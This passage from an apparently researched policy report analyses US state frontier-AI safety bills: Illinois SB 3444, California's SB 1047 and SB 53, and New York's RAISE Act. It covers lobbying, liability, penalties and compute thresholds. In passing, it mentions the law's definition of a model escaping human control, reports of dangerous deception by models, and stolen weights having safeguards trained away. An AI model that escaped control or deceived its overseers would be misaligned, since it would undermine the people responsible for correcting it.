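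A company with its own safety protocol could also have met the conditions by signing the European Union's code of practice or making a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, Lehane had asked Newsom to recognise the same two routes. The whole Act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill in April 2026 and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A spokesperson said OpenAI liked approaches that reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported these statements, in which the company defended the bill without mentioning its liability shield.

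Anthropic publicly opposed the bill within days. Its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. This fits its position in 2024, when it asked California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that their poor precautions helped cause.

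Two law professors were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that for highly dangerous activities, the defendant's state of mind usually doesn't matter in law, so a victim need not prove even carelessness. Under SB 3444, the victim would have had to prove intent or recklessness, which is much harder. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil was not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in two other states on bills to increase developers' liability, but the bill's text confirms that the requirement was very weak.

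In May, OpenAI backed away from the shield. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer published in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it moved towards a common national approach, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for endorsement.

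That explanation is hard to accept. Cunningham himself had described the bill as OpenAI's initiative, and it contained very little to support besides the shield. Publishing a protocol and a report was only a condition of the shield, so a developer that published neither would have lost its protection from lawsuits but broken no rule.

The bill did not get far enough to test how much support a liability shield could win. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the committee deadline was extended three times before the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote. BillTrack50 showed no further action by July. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported and which lets the attorney general seek civil penalties.

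### Real obstacle or convenient objection?

Some evidence suggests that liability mattered. Anthropic changed its assessment of SB 1047 within a month of asking for amendments, the first of which concerned pre-harm enforcement. OpenAI's preferred bill in Illinois centered on protection from lawsuits, which a company indifferent to liability would have had no reason to promote. The Chamber had objected to penalties as early as April 2024, long before it could have known which objections would work.

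But most opponents did not act as if liability were decisive. The Chamber and the members of Congress kept their positions after the penalties were reduced, and OpenAI's general arguments against SB 1047 would still have applied after almost any amendment. In Illinois, OpenAI gave up the shield within about a month and supported a bill with penalties instead. It evidently wanted protection from lawsuits but did not make it a condition of its support.

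Existing law is another reason to doubt that liability is the main obstacle. Kohler and Klaus point out that AI developers must already take reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told Illinois senators that families have used it to sue over chatbots, Schweikert reports in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. If developers already had this duty, the amended SB 1047 mostly spelled it out, and Newsom's veto left them open to negligence suits. The bill would still have added to existing law by letting the state act against a developer that refused to test its models. A published protocol might also have helped victims in court by giving them a written standard to compare with the developer's conduct.

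Opponents who thought AI catastrophes were fantasy had an especially weak reason to fear liability for them. If a catastrophe never happens, a law that punishes companies only after one should cost them almost nothing. In July 2024, Anthropic suggested that its approach should therefore appeal to "honest skeptics", who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in. A sceptic could fairly reply that $500 million in damage from a cyberattack is realistic, or that even a baseless lawsuit is expensive to defend. But these objections support a higher damage threshold or a quick way to dismiss weak claims, rather than opposition to the whole bill.

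The objection to criminal penalties is probably popular partly because it is convenient. Legislators can easily understand it, companies can raise it while saying that they favour regulation in general, and it appeals to start-ups, investors and large developers who might agree on little else. Kohler and Klaus think that the perjury penalties and some unfamiliar legal language helped to make the bill a target for criticism. Anthropic said much the same to Newsom, and blamed the bill's supporters for recognising the problem only "very late in the process". The amendments appeared two weeks before the final votes, when opponents had already been campaigning for months. Even if concessions that late could not win opponents over, earlier ones might have kept some of them from joining the campaign.

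The fallback explains more, because many opponents had good reason to expect a veto, which would leave them with no new law. In the previous section's invented figures, a bill costs a company 30 and a stricter law would cost it 100. If the company sees a 10% chance of the stricter law, its expected cost without the bill is only 10. Softer penalties that cut the bill's cost from 30 to 20 would help the company, but it should still oppose the bill. On this account, the opponents may have sincerely disliked the penalties and still had no reason to change sides when Wiener reduced them.

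Unlike the Chamber, Anthropic saw a risk in having no law. It told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and that Congress would probably not act in time. A concession too small to win over the Chamber could therefore still win over Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill. It was objecting to officials telling developers how to make models safe, and capping damages would not have addressed that objection.

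## Why did California's second bill meet less opposition?

In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, according to San Francisco Public Press. A year later, the last committee list for SB 53 had nine opponents. SB 53 required much less of developers. They had to write their own safety plans, publish them and follow them, but faced no new liability for catastrophes. The bill also drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned, which made another veto less likely. Legislators weakened the bill further in its final weeks, but the groups already registered against it stayed opposed.

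### What the law requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. The law sets no standard for any of this, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework. If the developer changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

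A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

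When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

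Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also bars developers from punishing employees in safety roles for reporting violations or serious dangers. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

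The table compares the final versions of the two bills, based mainly on the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes; be able to shut models down; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
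| Liability | Developers liable for catastrophes that their carelessness helped cause | No new liability for harm caused by AI |
| Audits | Outside auditor required | None |
| Regulator | New Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; an existing office collects reports and the attorney general enforces |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
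| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ calculations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |

SB 1047's penalties for a model trained with $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but they would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. SB 53's penalties are far smaller, but the attorney general can seek them for a missing document even when nobody is in danger.

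### The governor's expert group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Inside Global Tech (2025) reported that the group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June.

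The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and test results, and cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about lung cancer. It proposed mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy. It thought disclosure would not be enough without independent evaluation, because developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own technology.

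The report endorsed no bill, but Wiener could build on its recommendations. SB 53 had no transparency duties when the Senate passed it unanimously in May. The Assembly added them starting in July. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, matched each of its main provisions to passages in the report. Transformer observed that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but that it did not seriously discuss legal liability.

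The report also changed how opponents argued. In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce said no amendment could repair SB 1047. In July 2025, according to California Assembly staff, the Chamber and its allies told Wiener they expected amendments could resolve their concerns about SB 53. They complained that the bill departed from the report, which had warned against deciding which developers to regulate by their size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. They also cited the report's advice to be careful about publishing specific vulnerabilities. These objections were much narrower than opposing any state regulation of frontier models.

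Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign the new bill by the end of the month. Opponents who also expected him to sign had a reason to negotiate, which may be as good an explanation for the Chamber's softer tone as the report is.

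### The late amendments

SB 53 was at its strictest in mid-July, after the Assembly's privacy committee had added audits and larger penalties. Amendments in late August and on 5 September then made the following changes:

- Annual independent audits, due to begin in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The bill now preempted local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since 1 January 2025.
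- Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) unless it led to death or injury.
- Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential.
- The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The September amendments cut the maximum penalty but raised the limit for minor violations. Under the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger at least twice. The limit for a first offence of that kind was already $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, carried a penalty of at most $10,000, or nothing if it was a first offence and the developer fixed the problem within 30 days. The September text replaced these tiers with a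 single $1 million limit, required courts to consider severity, and removed the grace period. The Chamber's coalition, which had asked for a 60-day grace period, complained of a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error".

It is hard to find out who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesperson, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade association. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual edits.

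Legislators made several changes that the Chamber coalition had requested in its July letter, which may partly explain the weaker opposition. They removed the attorney general's power over the bill's scope, reduced the number of overlapping definitions, required less detailed disclosures, and let companies use the model documentation they already publish. The coalition had also objected to classing contractors as employees in the whistleblower provisions, but suggested a separate category of "covered person" that would protect both. Legislators went further and left contractors out of the protections altogether.

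The coalition did not get every change it wanted. The bill still determined which developers it covered partly by revenue, and it did not clearly exempt developers from duties for models that other companies have substantially modified.

### Who changed position

In the September committee analysis, Anthropic was the only large AI developer among the supporters. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. All six groups had held the same positions in July.

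The list of opponents grew as the bill weakened. The Consumer Technology Association, a software trade association and a Los Angeles business federation joined the list between July and September. They may have needed time to respond, because the July list came only eight days after the transparency duties appeared in the bill. But lack of time does not explain the position of the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which discussed the 5 September text in a joint letter and still opposed it unless amended.

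Wiener did not lose any registered supporters over the concessions either. All 40 supporters listed in July were still listed in September, along with 16 new ones, including the state's federation of labour unions. Some groups may have been unhappy with the final text but had no time to say so.

Only six organisations had registered against the bill by mid-July, so the late amendments cannot explain most of the fall from 165 opponents to nine. The bill's narrower design and the governor's report were already in place and are better explanations. The amendments may still have helped keep large companies quiet or secure Newsom's signature, since his office took part in the discussions.

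Some of the opposition had also become less visible. Transformer reported that companies were mostly taking their complaints to Wiener's office instead of publishing them. Their complaints were now about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws. Meta launched a political fund to fight AI regulation in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed a similar one. A bill can therefore have few public opponents even when there is a well-funded campaign against AI laws in general.

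The committee lists end there because the bill passed within days. When Newsom signed it, San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic was the only company in the industry that had publicly supported it and that Google had taken no public position.

### Why Anthropic supported it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and it said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Its main argument was that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

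This motive differs slightly from the one in Kennard's model, which is to raise rivals' costs. If OpenAI and Google already did most of what SB 53 required, the law would have added little to their costs and given Anthropic little advantage over them. But Anthropic could gain some assurance that a competitor would not later drop its safety work to save time or money. It might also have gained a more direct advantage over Meta, the one major developer that Transformer said had not signed the European Union's code of practice.

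Wiener's late concessions probably did not win Anthropic over. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for future improvements, including more detail about developers' tests and authority for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just weakened the bill on both points. Anthropic would presumably have accepted something closer to the July version, though it had helped shape that version. Committee staff noted that the $100 million revenue threshold added in July had recently appeared in Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law.

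Anthropic's endorsement shows that a developer will support a law that mostly requires what it already does, but it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to an expensive new duty.

### What OpenAI asked for

In a letter dated 11 August 2025, when the strict version of SB 53 was before the Assembly, Lehane asked Newsom to accept the European code or a federal agreement as compliance. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models for national security risks. Lehane argued that accepting either one would avoid duplication, and that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests require access to sensitive information.

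The proposal would have removed much of what SB 53 was meant to add. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under European law, whereas SB 53 requires publication. A company that had signed the code could have met California's requirements without publishing a framework. Lehane also asked for companies to be recognized when they signed an agreement, without requiring that they keep to it.

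The final law has a much narrower version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting, but only if the rule is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks SB 53. Following the European code is not accepted as a substitute, and companies must still publish a framework.

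In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. OpenAI said large companies could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not. By then, the July amendments had excluded developers with revenue of $100 million or less. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's professed interest in harmonising rules "very disingenuous", because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected it simply wanted fewer bills.

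A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* described this change as a "surprising 180". Given the lobbying that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Lehane's later claim that the company "has supported" the law is misleading if it refers to 2025. But his letter did not ask Newsom to veto the bill, so "opposed" may also be too strong. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI tried to weaken California's requirements before they became law and endorsed them afterwards.

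### Did the sponsors give away too much?

Critics thought the final bill had been weakened. Transformer called it "watered-down" and said that, without audits, enforcement relied more on trust than on verification. Catching a company that broke its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, and the amendments had reduced the number of insiders with protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the same late changes. The companies' published documents may also have gaps, because developers can redact trade secrets if they explain why. The law gives officials no express right to inspect the redacted material, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies.

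The change to incident reports is probably the most serious loss. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief who copied a model's weights could train away its safeguards. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days. The final law doesn't require a report until somebody is hurt, when a warning is much less useful. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that such a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag". The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed required a report when an incident gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

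The complaint about fines is weaker. The law fines developers for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, or for making false statements, and not for the disaster itself. San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life, but victims could still sue for damages because the law leaves existing remedies in place. However, $1 million is very little for these companies, and a developer might decide that a violation was worth the fine. Tsalidis thought that even a low fine would have some effect, because without one companies would have no reason to comply.

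The sponsors replied that the bill was a way to gather evidence. Woodside said that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, and that disclosure would help legislators design later rules. Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and argued that a disaster without any rules in place would provoke a much harsher reaction. His office stressed that the law turned voluntary promises into legal duties, and that no other jurisdiction required companies to report dangerous deception by their models. The audits would not have started until 2030, so a later legislature still had time to restore them.

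Transformer suggested that published frameworks could also help people who sue, much as SB 1047's protocols might have done.

SB 53's enforcement faced an early test in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

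## Do narrower thresholds win over universities, start-ups and open-model developers?

Narrower thresholds have won over few of these opponents, largely because SB 1047 would already have exempted most of them. Hardly any university or start-up could afford to train a model large enough to be covered. Many opposed the bill anyway because they build on models that large companies give away, and they feared those companies would stop. SB 53 eased that fear mainly by placing lighter requirements on large developers. The computing threshold that the two bills share is also outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below it.

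### How a threshold sets a law's reach

A law's thresholds can be based on the model, using the amount or cost of the computing used to train it, or on the company, using its revenue or research spending. Most of the AI safety laws combine both kinds of test.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold but below California's.

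Training cost also depends on the price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. If the rental price halved, the same model would cost about $69 million and the law would no longer cover it.

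| Law or proposal | Operations used in training | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $100 million spent on training |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
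| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ | None |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Over 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion |

The American laws resemble each other because legislators copied California. Governor Hochul replaced the text of the New York bill with language that matched California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) reuses SB 53's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, notes that Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach.

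Adapted models need their own rule because a company can fine-tune an open model that cost somebody else $200 million, changing its behaviour for a few thousand dollars. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original.

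### Who would have been covered?

A university laboratory that spends $2 million on computing to train a model could buy about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the prices above, roughly a seventieth of California's threshold and a seventh of Europe's. None of these laws would impose their frontier duties on it. The computing test protects the laboratory, since a large university's revenue can easily exceed $500 million.

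A start-up that spends $1 million adapting a large company's open model is exempt too. Under SB 1047, it would have been far below both limits for fine-tuning. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the 10²⁶ threshold, so a start-up does not become one by adding a little training to a model that someone else had already taken past it.

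But the company that released the original model had to take reasonable care over what other people might turn it into, because SB 1047 also applied to "covered model derivatives", which, as Inside Global Tech explained, included modified copies. Exempting start-ups would not have solved this problem, which was serious for anyone releasing open models because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

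A large developer with revenue of $10 billion might have two models, one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 5 × 10²⁵. SB 53 requires a safety framework and a transparency report only for the bigger model. It encourages but does not require the company to report serious incidents involving the smaller one.

The revenue threshold matters only to companies that have trained a frontier model and are still fairly small. SB 53 had no financial threshold in early July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). An Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million in the final weeks. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The increase freed a developer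 with revenue of $300 million from publishing a safety framework, though it must still publish a short report on each frontier model and report serious incidents. All the opponents registered in July were still on the committee's 11 September list, although some may not have had time to respond to the change.

### The academic split over SB 1047

Some of the best-known AI researchers took opposite sides on California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill, which they considered the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did faculty at several University of California campuses.

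Li argued in *Fortune* that requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models would discourage people from building on open ones, and that universities would lose access to models they needed for research. Ng and LeCun argued that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Some of these opponents also had commercial interests. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm campaigning against the bill. These interests are a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them, since professors with no such ties also worried about open models.

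The simplest objection to SB 1047, that small companies and laboratories would have to comply, was mostly wrong. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill would not apply to them "at all" unless they trained a model with $100 million of computing, fine-tuned such a model for $10 million, or rented out a very large computer cluster. He said legislators would need to pass another law to change this. A state agency could have adjusted the threshold for the amount of computing from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

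The fear of losing open models was more reasonable. The final bill partly addressed it by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control. But developers could still have been liable for catastrophes involving modified copies. SB 53 removed that liability and the duty to hold back dangerous models. Both changes concern what large developers must do, and they would have helped universities just as much if the thresholds had stayed the same.

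Ng and LeCun's objection still applies to SB 53, which regulates models rather than uses. A higher threshold also wouldn't satisfy a researcher who considers AI catastrophes too speculative to legislate about. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models was an argument for covering more models.

### Did any of the critics change sides?

Among the well-known academics, Li comes closest to having changed sides. She lobbied against SB 1047 and then co-led the governor's working group, but the group endorsed no bill, and several people wrote its report. Li is not among SB 53's nine registered opponents, but she does not appear to have endorsed the bill publicly. Without a dated position from her on SB 53, there is not enough evidence to say she changed sides.

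Li's new role may explain her shift in position as much as any change of mind does. An opponent of a bill only has to say what is wrong with it, but Newsom had asked Li's group to work out what the state should do. The group therefore had to propose rules it could accept, and it settled on disclosure and outside verification.

There is better evidence for Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who expected Newsom to sign its successor, SB 53. In an August 2025 blog post, he credited SB 53's drafters with restraint and respect for technical reality. He later joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, which calls SB 53 a "critical first step", and has since moved to OpenAI. Ball praised the bill's restraint in general, so his praise is weak evidence that the thresholds in particular won him over.

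*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. This support is notable because the institute usually distrusts regulation, but it would count as a change of side only if Bailey or the institute had opposed an earlier bill.

### Public computing as an inducement

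California also offered universities something they wanted: CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing that no single company would control. SB 53 assigns its design to a 14-member consortium, with four seats for the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to house the cluster within the University of California, which may accept private donations for it.

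The University of California registered in support of SB 53 and had an obvious reason to like its CalCompute provision. But SB 1047 had also included CalCompute, and faculty at the university's campuses still opposed that bill, so the promise of computing power evidently did not outweigh their other objections. The promise may have mattered more once the liability provisions were gone, or the university's administrators may have valued it more than its professors did.

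The promise was also fairly weak. The consortium begins work only if the legislature provides money, and its first task is to report by January 2027 on how to create the cluster. The law itself provides no chips to laboratories that need them now. Massachusetts has proposed a similar cluster, MassCompute, in its public universities, along with a fund that could give grants to AI companies, entrepreneurship programmes and researchers. CalCompute gives start-ups little direct reason to support a safety bill that does not regulate them, but the Massachusetts fund would give them one.

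### The campaign against New York's bill

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Opponents still campaigned against it in the name of start-ups and open science.

The AI Alliance is an association of companies and research institutions, including Meta, IBM and several universities. Two days before the bill passed, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would act as a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It argued that developers could not foresee every use of a model they had given away, so they would respond to the bill by barring New York companies from using the model. It said start-ups would then have to pay for a closed model or use an outdated one.

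This argument had some force against the June version, which prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard would be harder for the developer of an open model to meet, because it cannot monitor users or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, as a company that sells access to its model can. The Alliance exaggerated when it extended the complaint to the bill's transparency rules, which would not have stopped anyone from releasing a model.

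The Alliance began advertising against the bill on 23 November, while Hochul was considering it. Field (2025), in the Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put the cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and reported that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. In them, the Alliance warned that the bill would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 jobs in New York.

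Field named New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth and Northeastern among the Alliance's members, and asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. The universities may not have known, so their membership is poor evidence that their leaders or professors opposed the bill. Their membership did let the Alliance, whose members also included Meta, present itself as a voice for academic research. Several of the universities also had partnerships with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, or received funding from them, but Field found no evidence that these companies had asked them to oppose the bill.

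Start-ups were even more prominent in a larger campaign earlier that year. The American Innovators Network, whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads from June to early August, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of the ads called the bill bad for New York's start-ups. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the final text. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, also signed the large trade associations' letter opposing the bill, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

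Investors have reasons to fight a law that exempts nearly every company they own. They hope a few of those companies will grow past the threshold, and many of the others depend on models from developers already above it. A narrow law also sets a precedent for broader ones. Raising the threshold would do little to address these concerns.

Hochul's rewrite weakened the open-model objection by removing its strongest basis, the ban on risky releases. Despite this large concession, the Alliance, which had raised the objection, does not appear to have endorsed the law afterwards.

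### What a computing threshold misses

In its June letter, the Alliance also called training compute a "bad proxy for actual risk", because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Evidence from Anthropic supports this. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

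SB 53 counts all of a developer's training on a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Anthropic's figures already include this later training, according to a social media clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so counting it doesn't bring these models back under the law. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that Anthropic's largest models do exceed 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but the framework need not apply to most of the models it sells.

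Anthropic published safety reports on its models before any law required it to, so the gap may not change its own conduct much. The gap matters more for rivals that might cut back their safety work, which Anthropic had hoped SB 53 would prevent.

SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, so the concessions California's legislators made in 2025 did not create it. The legislators had some warning in March 2025, when Anthropic said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations and a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as Willison (2025) recorded. The model would have met neither of SB 1047's thresholds. The $100 million minimum that reassured start-ups would have exempted it even if an agency had lowered the computing threshold.

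A lower threshold keeps covering models of a given ability for longer, but not indefinitely. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for that ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and with 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. A lower threshold also covers many more models in the meantime. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The paper also considers a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year, but a developer could not be sure years ahead whether its next model would qualify.

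That uncertainty is one reason legislators still base thresholds on computing power despite its faults. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can't measure the model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists early predictability, simplicity and outside verification among the criteria for the state's annual review of SB 53's definitions. In its comments on the working group's report, LawAI, a legal think tank, also preferred computing thresholds, but it stressed that any threshold will become obsolete and that governments must be able to update it quickly.

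California made its threshold harder to change when it took away the attorney general's power to update it. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would then have to pass another bill, which both large and small developers could fight. A fixed threshold reassures companies that officials will not suddenly regulate them, but powerful models can fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

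A test of company size can ease this conflict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵ but covering only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything. A university or a start-up adapting an open model would stay exempt, even if training became more efficient. The proposal would still miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, the case Newsom raised in 2024.

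Newsom went further in November 2026, when his office announced recommendations for state safety standards "that all AI companies must follow" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt that wording without an exemption for small companies, start-ups will have a much better reason to object than they had with SB 1047.

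## Do private auditors win support that a state regulator does not?

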